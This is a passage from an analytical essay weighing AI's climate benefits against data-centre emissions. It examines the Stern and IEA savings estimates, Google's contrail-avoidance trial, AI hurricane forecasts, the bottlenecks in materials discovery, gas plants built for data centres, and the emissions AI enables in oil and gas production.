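Stern and colleagues compare the savings with the emissions from all data centres, including those used for work unrelated to the climate. They expect those emissions to reach 0.4 to 1.6 GtCO2e a year by 2035, depending on how widely people use AI and how clean the grid becomes. The upper end is cautious, as the IEA expects only about 0.35. Even with the team's lowest estimate of savings and highest estimate of emissions, AI would save 1.6 GtCO2e a year on balance.

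However, this calculation subtracts something close to a forecast of AI's emissions from an estimate of what AI could save. Companies are already building the data centres, whereas most of the savings depend on decisions that farmers, drivers and grid operators have yet to make. The result therefore shouldn't be treated as a forecast of net savings.

The kinds of AI that use the most electricity may also differ from the kinds that cut emissions. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), one of the groups behind Joshi's review, published a comparison of how much power each type of AI is likely to use with how many climate claims refer to it. The IEA reports, for example, that an AI model can produce a weather forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. A European forecasting centre's model uses about a thousandth of the electricity that a conventional forecast needs, not counting training. Wind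 farms could have such forecasts even if nobody built another large data centre. The Stern estimate therefore supports the view that AI as a whole could be good for the climate, but it doesn't show that the additional data centres for frontier AI would save at least as much carbon as they emit.

The team left out rebound effects, the extra consumption that follows when something becomes cheaper or more efficient, because they consider them too hard to predict. They add that some could be positive, for example if the saved energy were used to capture carbon. They also left out the use of AI in polluting industries.

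Judging by IEA figures, this second omission probably has little effect on emissions. The IEA expects AI to cut the cost of a new deepwater oil field by up to 10%, or about $2.50 a barrel. It estimates that even a $10 fall in the oil price would add only as much to emissions as 20 million cars do, which is likely to be less than 0.1 GtCO2e a year.

Coal could have a larger effect. The IEA thinks AI-based maintenance could keep power plants running four years longer, which could postpone the retirement of 170 gigawatts of coal plants by 2035. If those plants ran half the time and clean power would otherwise have replaced them, they would emit about 0.7 GtCO2e a year, more than Stern and colleagues expect AI to cut from cars. The IEA sees an advantage in the delay, because countries could avoid building new plants that would then run for decades. The effect on emissions will depend on what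 each country would otherwise have built.

Outsiders can't easily test how much the result depends on the team's judgements. A technical annex explains the method, but Systemiq holds the supporting data and releases them only on request, citing their sensitivity. The team itself criticises the industry's studies for incomplete disclosure. The authors declare no competing interests, and a public research council and two foundations funded their work. However, they received comments from Demis Hassabis and from James Manyika of Google, and Stern had set out the idea a year earlier in *Green and intelligent* (Stern, 2024), a guest post on Google's website. None of this shows bias, but it is a good reason to publish the model, so that sceptics could lower the ratings and see how much of the estimated emissions cut remained.

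### The IEA's lower figure

In April 2025, the IEA made a more cautious estimate of how much AI could cut emissions if applications that companies already use spread through whole sectors by 2035. It allowed for regions without the necessary digital infrastructure and excluded future discoveries. On these assumptions, AI would avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 across industry, transport and buildings. The IEA gives the reduction from existing AI as around 5% of energy-related emissions in its summary, but around 4% in the chapter with the calculation.

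The individual savings are modest. Heavy industry might use 2% to 6% less energy, a driver who takes better routes might save 5% to 10% of the fuel, and an office with well-controlled heating and cooling might save about 10%. These percentages come from real cases, so they deserve more trust than guesses about future products. But factories that adopt AI later may not save as much as the ones that tried it first.

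Much of the difference between the IEA's estimate of 1.4 billion tonnes and Stern's figures is due to food, which the IEA doesn't cover. Without meat and dairy, Stern's total is 2.3 to 2.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The rest is due to other differences in what they count. The IEA, for instance, leaves out improvements in how power plants run but includes factories, lorries and aircraft, which Stern and colleagues omit.

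The IEA sees no momentum toward the wide adoption its estimate assumes, and says that without the right conditions AI's effect on emissions could be marginal even in 2035. In 2025 it described the total effect as still quite marginal. Google and BCG's older estimate of a 5% to 10% cut by 2030 now looks out of reach unless adoption speeds up enormously in the next four years. The IEA also says rebound effects could cancel the savings, and it doesn't try to set an upper limit on those effects.

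Much less than full adoption of AI would offset the emissions from data centres. In the IEA's central case, existing applications would need to reach about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15% of other light industry. That seems achievable, but it would only bring AI's net effect on emissions to zero.

In April 2026, a second IEA study, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026), estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. At average emissions per unit of energy, this would avoid roughly 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, somewhat less than the 2025 estimate. The two studies may count different applications, so the difference doesn't mean that AI has become less useful. The 2026 estimate excludes the energy that AI-driven economic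 growth would use, which Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, shows separately.

### Why energy companies don't use more AI

Companies may not adopt AI even when it would save them money. The IEA estimates that AI could lower energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points in energy-intensive industries, where profit margins tend to be thin. But energy companies it surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to adoption, and also cited scattered data and worries about privacy and cybersecurity.

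Governments have done little about some of these problems. Policies for open electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of energy demand. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this with the capacity of data centres designed for AI, which more than tripled in 18 months.

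Grid operators are cautious about AI because a mistake can black out a city. The IEA asked operators in 13 countries how they use it. Nearly 70% used it to plan maintenance and 54% to plan grid development, but only 23% used it to run the grid in real time. Some of the others avoid it in real-time operation or use it only to advise staff. This counts against Stern's figure for the power sector, because reducing curtailment depends heavily on operators' hourly decisions.

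A common obstacle in buildings is that the landlord pays for software to control the heating, but the tenants may get the lower bills. Many buildings also lack the sensors that the software needs.

Stronger general-purpose models might make up for some of the missing skills, which is the best argument here for faster progress. But a model can't install sensors in an old boiler room or make a company share data it regards as a trade secret. Stronger models might even worsen worries about security. The IEA says that cyberattacks on energy utilities tripled in four years and became more sophisticated because of AI, although defenders use AI too. A grid operator who fears such attacks may well connect fewer devices.

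Stern emphasizes policy more than speed. In the LSE announcement, he says that without active public policy, companies may have only weak commercial incentives to use AI for these purposes, and he calls for targeted public investment and shared data. A government could start on both with existing AI.

### What this means for frontier AI

The IEA's figures make a good case for using AI more. They support premise 2, that AI can reduce the harm from climate change substantially, if a cut of 4% or 5% in energy emissions counts as substantial. But they don't support premise 3, that the reduction depends on stronger AI, because the IEA counted only applications that already exist. In the inequality given earlier, the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes therefore adds nothing to s, the yearly saving that only stronger AI can deliver.

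Stern's estimate is harder to classify because the team says it considers AI "in its current format and applications", yet much of the saving depends on proteins and batteries that nobody has found. Current tools may be enough to find them. The team's examples are two specialised DeepMind tools, AlphaFold and GNoME. GNoME has proposed more than 2 million crystal structures that could be useful in energy technology. A frontier model might use these tools better than a human chemist, but the team didn't try to estimate by how much.

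Neither study compares a world where frontier AI advances quickly with one where it advances slowly, so neither gives a value for s or for t, the number of years by which speed would bring the saving forward. Still, s could be above zero. The IEA left out breakthroughs because it had no way to count them, and it thinks faster innovation could be one of AI's most important long-term effects on energy. For example, researchers have made less than 0.01% of the possible perovskites, a family of materials that could lead to cheaper solar panels. If a stronger model found one that was stable and easy to manufacture, the benefit might eventually exceed everything in the IEA's estimate. General-purpose models have also improved a lot since both studies appeared in 2025.

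Little of that benefit would arrive by 2035, though. Even if AI halved the usual time from invention to mass market, the process would still take about 25 years. The IEA says bringing a product to market is often harder than discovering it, and recommends investment in automated laboratories so that testing can keep up with AI's suggestions. A model that arrives two years earlier could save nearly the full two years where laboratories have run out of good candidate materials, but it may only lengthen the queue where they already have more than they can test. To estimate the value of faster AI development, researchers would have to find out which situation is more common for batteries, for solar materials and for proteins.

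## Google's contrail trial: benefits from specialised tools and the case for stronger models

The Stern and IEA figures are mostly calculations of what AI could save. Randomised experiments that measure a climate benefit are much rarer. Google and American Airlines ran one in early 2025, on about 2,400 transatlantic flights, and Beebe relies on it in his Heatmap essay.

The trial was about contrails, the white streaks that form behind aircraft. When a plane flies through cold, humid air, water freezes onto soot from its engines. Most contrails soon vanish, but in very humid air they spread into thin clouds that can last for hours and trap heat that would otherwise escape into space. At night these clouds only warm the planet, but by day they also reflect sunlight, so they may have no net effect or even cool it.

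Contrails cause 1% to 2% of global warming, according to the research group Contrails.org, cited in Fortune's *Google and the UK think changing flights paths could cut down on climate change* (2026). Armada and Vogler's *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* puts this at about a third of aviation's total climate impact. A small share of flights cause most of this warming, so airlines could prevent much of it by changing the altitude or route of a few planes, but it is difficult to know which ones.

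### How the trial worked

Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, describe a system with three parts:

1. A machine-learning model takes an ordinary weather forecast and estimates how likely a plane is to leave a visible contrail at each point. The team trained it on satellite images in which another program had matched contrails to flights.
2. The team multiplies that probability by the average warming from contrails at that latitude, season and time of day, and expresses the result in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.
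3. Route-planning software from the company Flightkeys counts each tonne as a cost of $50 and looks for the cheapest route overall, including fuel and delays.

For example, if a route's expected contrails amount to 20 tonnes, the software adds $1,000 to its cost. A climb that avoids them all for $300 of extra fuel is then worthwhile, but a detour that costs $1,200 is not.

The trial covered flights from the United States to Europe between 28 pairs of cities. Most of these flights cross the Atlantic at night. Every two or three weeks, the team randomly assigned each pair to a treatment group or a control group. They counted only flights with expected contrails of at least 10 tonnes. This left 1,232 treatment flights and 1,172 control flights over 17 weeks.

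For each treatment flight, the dispatcher (the airline employee who plans the flight) saw both the ordinary plan and one that avoided contrails, and could choose either. Control flights went ahead as usual. After the trial ended, an automated system compared satellite images with flight paths and winds to work out which planes had made contrails.

| Group | Flights | Share of distance with a visible contrail | Reduction against control, adjusted for aircraft type (95% interval) |
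|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,172 | 5.9% | |
| All treatment flights | 1,232 | 5.3% | 11.6% (2.1–20.3%) |
| Dispatcher chose the avoidance plan | 190 | 3.8% | 29.5% (9.7–46.0%) |
| Crew also flew it as planned | 112 | 2.1% | 62.0% (47.1–75.3%) |

### How much the detours achieved

The 62% figure that Google publicises covers only the 112 flights that followed an avoidance plan, and those flights were not a random sample. Dispatchers told the team that they used the plans less when busy. They may be busier in stormy weather, and storms could also affect contrails. To check for this, Sankar and colleagues compared the 112 flights with the ordinary plans the software had produced for the same journeys, and found that the detours cut expected contrails by 49%. A detour therefore seems to remove roughly half of the visible contrails, or somewhat more, when a crew flies it.

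The figure for all treatment flights comes from the random assignment, so it should be the more trustworthy one, but it is too high for the detours to explain. Dispatchers chose avoidance plans for 15% of the flights, and those flights made 29.5% fewer contrails, which would lower the rate for the whole group by only about 4.5%. The treatment flights on ordinary plans also made about 6% fewer contrails than the control flights, probably because of chance or differences between the routes. The statistical test also treats every flight as independent, but the team assigned whole routes for weeks at a time, and flights on one route share much of their weather. The interval is therefore probably too narrow.

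The main obstacle was low uptake, at 112 of the 1,232 treatment flights, or 9.1% (Sankar and colleagues give 7.8%, which doesn't match their counts). Dispatchers disliked plans that made a plane descend and climb again mid-flight. Their screens showed the contrail regions only from above, so they couldn't see why a change of altitude would help. A feature that makes it easier to follow the standard Atlantic tracks did not work with the contrail plans. About half of the flights with an avoidance plan departed from it in the air, and the team suggests showing pilots the contrail forecast too.

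Avoiding contrails may burn extra fuel. In simulations, the increase is 0.1% to 0.2% across an airline's flights, which is too small for this trial to detect. The 112 flights used 0.02% more fuel than the control flights, with an interval from 1.17% less to 1.16% more. Even the upper end would probably leave a net benefit. A plane that burns 50 tonnes of fuel emits about 158 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so 1.16% more fuel would add less than 2 tonnes, while halving a contrail equivalent to 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide would save 5 tonnes.

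That comparison depends on how much warming each contrail causes, which the trial did not measure. In the open peer review of *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026), one referee accepted the reduction in contrails but called the warming estimates "more or less random", because they use averages when the actual weather matters most. The team replied that it counts warming only from contrails detected by satellite, and it added a second estimate based on the weather at the time. For the 112 flights, the first method gives a 69% reduction in warming and the second gives 83%. The other referee wanted much more detail on the forecasting model and errors in humidity data.

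The satellite also misses many contrails, especially thin ones. This may matter little, because in one simulation that Sankar and colleagues cite, the contrails that the satellite can detect at some point in their lives account for 97% of the heat that contrails trap. Several members of the team work for Google, American Airlines or Flightkeys, so results from outsiders would be useful.

Fortune reports that a larger trial has begun, in which air traffic controllers will direct hundreds of flights over the northeastern Atlantic up or down by as much as 2,000 feet. The British government is paying for more than half of the £5 million trial. This approach may solve the problem of uptake, since controllers will give the instructions and the changes won't depend on busy volunteers. In Asia, Armada and Vogler report early trials with Cathay Pacific on more than 80 flights, with an estimated reduction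 of about 40%.

If every airline halved its contrail warming, the world could avoid an estimated 0.5% to 1% of its warming. At the 9% uptake of the American Airlines trial, the benefit would be less than 0.1% of warming. But it would arrive quickly, because contrails last for hours, while carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

### Forecasting hurricanes

AI weather forecasts can reduce the harm from storms, though they do not cut emissions. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) puts the toll of tropical cyclones at more than 700,000 deaths and $1.4 trillion in losses over 50 years. In August 2026 the company and its partners published a forecasting model in *Nature*. They tested it on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, and its three-day forecasts were on average about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. They compare that extra day to a decade of normal progress.

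Results from live hurricane seasons are more convincing than tests on past storms, because nobody can tune a model to a storm that hasn't happened. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) compared forecasts for 2026 up to 6 September. He found that DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than any other public model, and up to 30% better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center at five days. For storm strength, it only matched the official forecasts, and an older method that blends and corrects several models did best.

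Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida, in October. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind's model, three days ahead, predicted the landfall correctly to within a few hours, while the main physics-based models put it too far west and at least a day late. One storm is weak evidence, but the season's average also favours DeepMind's model.

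The National Hurricane Center has been more cautious. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said that across many storms the official forecast was more skilful than any single model. That seems wrong for the paths of Atlantic storms in 2025, since Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranks DeepMind's model first and the official forecast second. Hogsett also mentioned consistency, and Hurricane Lowell supports his point. As the storm approached Hawaii, DeepMind's forecasts were the most accurate overall but jumped back and forth, while the official track shifted steadily east. An official deciding whether to evacuate an island may prefer the steadier forecast.

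The sources are less independent than they look, because James Franklin and Hogsett both co-wrote the *Nature* paper. Franklin compiled the season's figures for Lowry, and Hogsett's new company analysed Isaias. This overlap is no reason to reject their figures, because anyone can compare the public forecasts with where the storms went.

The contest between AI and human forecasters is also partly artificial, because the Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). CIRA's *New Publication* (2026) reports that the Center's Atlantic track forecasts that year were more accurate than their 2020–2024 average at every lead time. AI may have contributed to the improvement.

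These comparisons didn't measure lives saved. An extra day helps only if officials issue a warning and people have somewhere to go. Still, cyclones have killed about 14,000 people a year on average, so preventing one in 20 of those deaths would save about 700 lives a year.

### Would slower frontier AI have delayed these tools?

Premise 3 holds that the benefit depends on more capable AI and on having it sooner. Both tools are specialised, and the hurricane model is small. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. They trained four neural networks, each with about 180 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the four networks combined.

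Training each network took three days on many AI chips, equivalent to about 490 days on a single chip. If a chip costs $4 an hour to rent, training all four networks cost less than $200,000. That leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but a university or a national weather service could afford it. After training, one chip produces a 15-day forecast in about a minute.

The data were probably harder to replace than the computing power. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained the hurricane model on decades of weather records from the European weather centre and on an international archive of storm tracks. Every new forecast also starts from the centre's estimate of the current atmosphere, which its conventional physics-based system produces. The contrail model uses the same centre's forecasts. Ending government funding for weather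 satellites would harm these tools far more than limiting the size of chatbots.

Specialised tools can also improve without getting larger. The European centre's own AI model badly underestimated the strength of cyclones, so its developers added a correction that ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes as relatively simple. Lowry reports that the correction cut the error to a third in tests on storms from 2025.

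Slower frontier development could have delayed the tools indirectly. Alet, Price and colleagues partly credit the methods driving the wider AI boom for recent advances in weather forecasting. Their networks include a transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, and the team trained them on chips that Google develops for all its AI work. Google paid the researchers out of its profits. If investors had lost interest in AI in 2018, the hurricane model might well have come later.

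But the transformer dates from 2017, and a network of 180 million parameters would be far below any plausible limit on frontier training. A rule that stopped companies from training larger language models after 2023 would have left the method, the data and enough chips available, and might have freed some engineers to work on weather. Sankar and colleagues do report using a frontier model, Google's Gemini, but they used it to draft parts of their paper.

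The yearly benefit that only stronger AI can deliver (s) is therefore close to zero for contrails and hurricanes, as it is for the existing applications that the IEA counted.

### What stronger general models could add

Advocates of faster development can object that these two cases are unrepresentative. Weather is unusually well suited to specialised tools, because agencies have recorded it for decades and tomorrow's weather shows whether today's forecast was right. Contrails are similar, since satellites photograph the result of each flight. A chemist looking for a better battery material has scattered papers, few records of failed experiments and no regular new measurements to check predictions against. The chemist has to read, form a hypothesis, write a simulation and decide what to try next, and a general-purpose model can help with all of these tasks.

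General models have also become very good at research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a system built on an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Fortune (2026) reports that at one point the system had 10,000 sub-agents working on different parts and variations of the problem. The proof won't improve hurricane forecasts, because forecasters already solve their equations approximately. But a system that can coordinate so many sub-agents on a mathematical problem might also be able to coordinate research on catalysts, fusion reactor designs or ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

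Stronger AI could also save far more emissions than contrail forecasts can. Suppose a cheap catalyst for making clean fuel would save 1 GtCO2e a year, and stronger AI would bring it forward by three years. That would save an extra 3 GtCO2e, about 5% of a year's world emissions. There may be dozens of such inventions, and nobody can predict which will succeed. On this view, the savings from existing tools are a poor measure of what stronger AI could save.

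General models could help even with the contrail system. Its forecasts worked well, but dispatchers needed a better display and an explanation of each detour. A coding model could build the display, and a language model could explain why a plan includes a descent. Today's models can probably do both, though, so this is a reason to use general AI more widely and only a weak reason to develop the next model faster.

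The argument about discovery is the strongest case for premise 3. It depends on whether developing ideas faster would lead to products faster. A computer can check a mathematical proof as soon as it is complete, but a battery material has to be predicted, made in a laboratory, and then produced in a factory at a price that customers will pay.

### From a predicted material to a factory

AI has made the first stage very fast. When Google DeepMind announced GNoME in 2023, it identified about 380,000 of the 2.2 million proposed crystals as the most stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted structures independently. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. A crystal that is stable in a calculation should not break down into other compounds, but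 the calculation doesn't show how to make the crystal or whether it would work well in a battery.

Making a material and identifying it correctly is harder. Also in 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. In January 2025 Microsoft published MatterGen, a model that proposes materials with a requested property. Microsoft's team requested a certain stiffness, made one of the proposed compounds and measured a stiffness about 15% below the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound had been in the literature since 1972 and was in the model's training data. The stiffness prediction was still fairly good, but if Juelsholt is right, the compound wasn't a discovery.

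These mistakes are fixable, and several companies are now trying to speed up the laboratory stage. Periodic Labs, founded in 2025 by a former OpenAI research leader and one of GNoME's creators, plans to have AI choose experiments for robots to carry out. CuspAI, a British company, designs materials for uses such as capturing carbon dioxide. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into such companies, but that shows only what they expect. Stronger evidence would be a material that outsiders have made, tested and found better than what is already on sale.

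Some of the delay is physical. If a battery must survive 1,000 charges and each full cycle takes four hours, the test takes more than five months, however capable the model that proposed the material. Engineers then have to scale production from grams to tonnes, find suppliers, satisfy safety regulators and persuade a carmaker to redesign its battery pack. John Goodenough's group reported the battery material lithium iron phosphate in 1997. Researchers spent years improving its conductivity, and companies spent many more building factories and cutting costs. It reached nearly half of the electric-car battery market only in about 2024.

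If a new material needed two years of searching, five of laboratory work and 13 of scaling up, an AI model that found the candidate instantly would shorten the total from 20 years to 18. To save more time, the model would have to shorten the later stages as well.

A stronger model could shorten laboratory testing by choosing better candidates. If one candidate in ten survives testing and each test takes six months, a laboratory that tests them one at a time needs five years on average to find a good one. If a stronger model raises the success rate to one in three, the average falls to a year and a half. That saves three and a half years, which is longer than the whole search stage, even though each test still takes six months. A model could also help design the factory. These possibilities make it plausible that s is well above zero, and they are a better argument than the number of predicted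 crystals.

But raising the success rate probably takes more than general intelligence. A model needs to learn why materials fail, and chemists seldom publish their failures. Robotic laboratories could supply records of failed experiments, which would help specialised tools as well as frontier models. If experimental data is what's lacking, spending money on laboratories may lead to the battery sooner than spending the same amount on training a larger model.

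If the development of stronger models slowed, chemists would still have today's models, whose suggestions laboratories have barely begun to test. The climate benefit lost to a delay is only the difference between what a stronger model would have found and what researchers could find in the meantime with the current one. That difference could be large if each new generation solves problems that the last one couldn't, as has happened in mathematics, but it could be small where laboratories already have the backlog of untested materials described earlier.

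## The DICE-AI model and the data-centre build-out: how AI adds to emissions

A new battery material may take 20 years to reach the market, but AI models already use electricity. They are trained and run in data centres, large buildings that hold thousands of servers. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. It expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

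Data centres also store photographs and stream films, so only part of this is for AI. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* cites estimates that AI accounted for 15% to 20% of data-centre power demand in 2024, and suggests that the share could have approached half by the end of 2025.

AI's energy demand is growing even though, according to the IEA, the energy per AI task has fallen by at least 90% a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer, and many more people now use AI. The result is a rebound effect, in which total use rises by 20% if each task needs a tenth of the energy but people run 12 times as many.

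The IEA estimates that data centres emitted about 182 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and expects around 350 million (0.35 GtCO2e) in 2035, or 0.6% of the world's present emissions. A United Nations University study, reported in *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026), projects 399 million tonnes in 2030, from 935 TWh of electricity. The two bodies forecast similar electricity use, so they must differ on how clean that electricity will be. The UN figure implies 0.43 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, almost the same as in 2024, while the IEA expects power grids to get cleaner.

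*Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott 2026, Associated Press) describes an estimate that Harvard researchers published in November 2026 for the 403 largest data centres in the United States. Between May 2024 and April 2025, these centres used 82 TWh, more than half of it from fossil fuels, and caused 25.7 million tonnes of emissions. That is about as much as Denmark, a small country, and about 0.04% of the world's emissions. The researchers had to model much of this because companies disclose so little. Their estimate is two to three times as high as earlier ones but fits within the IEA's world total, with the 403 centres accounting for about a fifth of the electricity that data centres used worldwide and about a seventh of the emissions. The researchers worry more about the 2,000 further centres that companies plan to build.

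### Gas plants beside data centres

A new data centre in the United States may wait years for a grid connection, so some developers plan to build their own gas plants. Aliya Haq (2026), in *Clean energy’s role in the AI transformation*, cites data showing that developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts (GW) of off-grid gas by October 2026. The energy writer Chris Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, cites a count of 189 GW of gas projects tied to data centres and a Bloomberg analysis of 99 proposed plants with 126 GW of capacity. If companies built all 99 plants and ran them at normal rates, the plants would emit 318 million tonnes a year and raise US power industry emissions by about a fifth.

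Emissions of 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would nearly match the IEA's 2035 figure for all the world's data centres, but most of these plants will probably never be built. At a typical 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they would generate about 700 TWh a year, while the IEA expects data centres worldwide to need only 465 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. Nelder himself warns that developers often propose the same data centre in several places to see who offers the best terms.

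The IEA says satellite images show that work has begun at about a fifth of the American projects. It expects on-site gas plants with 15 to 27 GW of capacity to power data centres by 2030. At Bloomberg's rate, these plants would emit 38 to 68 million tonnes a year, or about 0.1% of world emissions. This estimate may be slightly too high, because a data centre without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, and the spare turbines will often be idle.

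The inequality given earlier should include these emissions, because a company that wants stronger models sooner needs more data centres sooner. In the earlier example, faster development brought forward a saving of 0.5 GtCO2e a year by two years, for a total benefit of 1 GtCO2e. If it also adds 0.05 GtCO2e a year for five years, the extra 0.25 GtCO2e cancels a quarter of that benefit. Data-centre emissions therefore weaken the climate case for speed, but they would cancel it only if the benefit were small.

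### The clean AI pledge at COP31

Governments discussed these emissions at COP31, the UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey. On 16 November 2026, the Turkish hosts and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's technology agency, launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*. Signatories promise to power AI more cleanly, measure its environmental effects and help poorer countries use it against climate change.

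The pledge is voluntary and creates "no new obligations". It calls for a larger share of clean power but doesn't specify how much or by when. Governments can select stronger promises in an annex, such as requiring AI infrastructure to run on low-emission energy, though only "progressively". Signatories can review their progress at the annual climate talks until 2030.

*COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reports that the pledge had 90 endorsers at its launch, including nine countries. South Korea was the only large economy among them, and Alibaba the only big technology company. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but pointed to its own target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity (emissions per kilowatt-hour) by 65% between 2019 and 2030. If Amazon used three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2019, it could meet this target and still emit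 slightly more than it did in 2019. That much growth is plausible, since Borenstein and McDermott cite a campaign group's finding that the biggest technology companies' electricity use rose by 240% in three years.

The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said at the launch that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now". Former US vice-president Al Gore was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that, according to Nicholas Stern, advanced AI will cut emissions by 6% to 9% by 2030. Stern and his colleagues in fact estimated only a potential saving, of 5% to 9% by 2035.

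### Does data-centre demand speed up clean power?

Ted Nordhaus (2026) defends the build-out in *Could AI Save the Planet?* He writes for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours technological solutions to environmental problems. Like Huang, he thinks AI's demand for electricity could lead to cleaner power. He notes that American utilities built most of their nuclear plants in response to the rapid growth in demand after the Second World War. More recently, growing grids in China, India and other developing countries sped up the spread of solar, wind and batteries.

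Coal power also grew in both periods. American utilities built many coal plants alongside the nuclear ones, and China has built more coal plants than the rest of the world combined while leading it in solar power. Fast growth in electricity demand gives utilities a reason to build whatever they can get approved, financed and connected. Whether data centres will make electricity cleaner depends on which power sources their owners are buying.

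Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These contracts, in which a company agrees to buy a plant's output for years, can help developers borrow the money to build. But some of these solar and wind farms would have found another buyer. Solar power is also so large already that data centres can't do much to make it cheaper. The IEA expects data centres to add 465 TWh of demand by 2030, which is about as much as the world's solar output grew in 2024 alone.

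Nuclear power is a better case for Nordhaus's argument, because small modular reactors, whose parts would be made in factories, are still at an early stage. By the end of 2024, data-centre operators had agreed to buy power from 25 GW of planned small reactors, and by April 2026 from 45 GW. If developers built all 45 GW and ran the reactors 90% of the time, the reactors would supply about 355 TWh a year, more than a third of what data centres are likely to use in 2030. By filling these early orders, builders could also learn to make later reactors more cheaply for everyone.

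However, these agreements commit the operator to buying electricity only if somebody builds the reactor, and the operator can usually withdraw if the project is late or too expensive. Microsoft's 2024 contract to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island is firmer, but it revives an old plant and won't make new ones cheaper. Buyers of gas turbines, by contrast, have ordered actual machines. Those orders rose by 70% in 2025, though not all of the turbines are for data centres.

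Extra demand also does little to get clean power built where the grid is the obstacle. Haq, who runs a clean-energy advocacy group, notes that in 2025 more than 1,700 GW of solar, wind and storage projects were waiting for a grid connection in the United States. Developers will abandon many of them, but they clearly want to build. A data centre that joins the same queue may even lengthen it. Haq adds that some communities now oppose solar farms and power lines because they suspect that data centres will get the electricity, so AI is slowing the growth of clean power in those places.

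A report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, concludes that fossil fuels, mainly gas, would meet most of AI's projected power demand if current US policies continue. According to Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren’t Being Counted*, the Union's point is about policy, so it is compatible with Nordhaus's view that the build-out is an opportunity. But so far the evidence that data centres speed up the growth of gas power is at least as good as the evidence that they speed up the growth of nuclear power. A government that wanted the result Nordhaus describes could expand the grid or require new data centres to provide their own clean power.

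### The oil and gas that AI helps to extract

Energy companies also use AI to find and produce fossil fuels. In August 2026, Will and Holly Alpine, Maksym Chepeliev and Nathan Geldner published a study in *npj Climate Action* of what they call "enabled emissions". Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables* describes these as the additional emissions from AI making fossil fuel production more productive. The researchers compared them with the emissions avoided when AI makes renewable energy more productive.

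The comparison therefore covers two effects of using AI in the energy industry. It excludes the electricity that data centres consume and savings elsewhere, such as in food or heating. Across 64 scenarios, productivity gains in fossil fuels raised the world's carbon emissions by roughly 1% to 5%. Emissions fell on balance only when AI did little for fossil fuel producers. The rise of nearly 5% reported in Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* is the upper end of this range. But even 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions is about 0.4 Gt a year, slightly more than the IEA expects from all data centres in 2035.

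By contrast, the IEA's oil figures, discussed earlier, imply an effect of less than 0.1 GtCO2e a year. Alpine and colleagues consider gas and coal as well as oil, but the estimates also depend heavily on how much productivity is expected to rise and how buyers respond. If AI lets one oil field produce an extra million barrels a day, the price falls a little and a costlier field elsewhere may close, so the net increase might be only a few hundred thousand barrels a day. If AI helps every producer at once, there is less room for such closures.

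Will and Holly Alpine used to work at Microsoft and now run a campaign against enabled emissions, according to Common Dreams, so they too have an interest in the result. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) quotes Holly Alpine's objection that most assessments weigh data centres' energy use against the emissions AI might help avoid, and ignore the extra fossil fuels it could help extract. Their basic complaint seems right, and Stern and colleagues did leave out polluting uses of AI.

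Still, this objection is mostly to how companies use AI, and only partly to faster development. An oil company can look for deposits with a specialised tool, just as an airline can use one to avoid contrails. If we leave out the savings that existing tools can deliver when we judge stronger models, we should also leave out the emissions those tools can cause.

### How the DICE-AI model works

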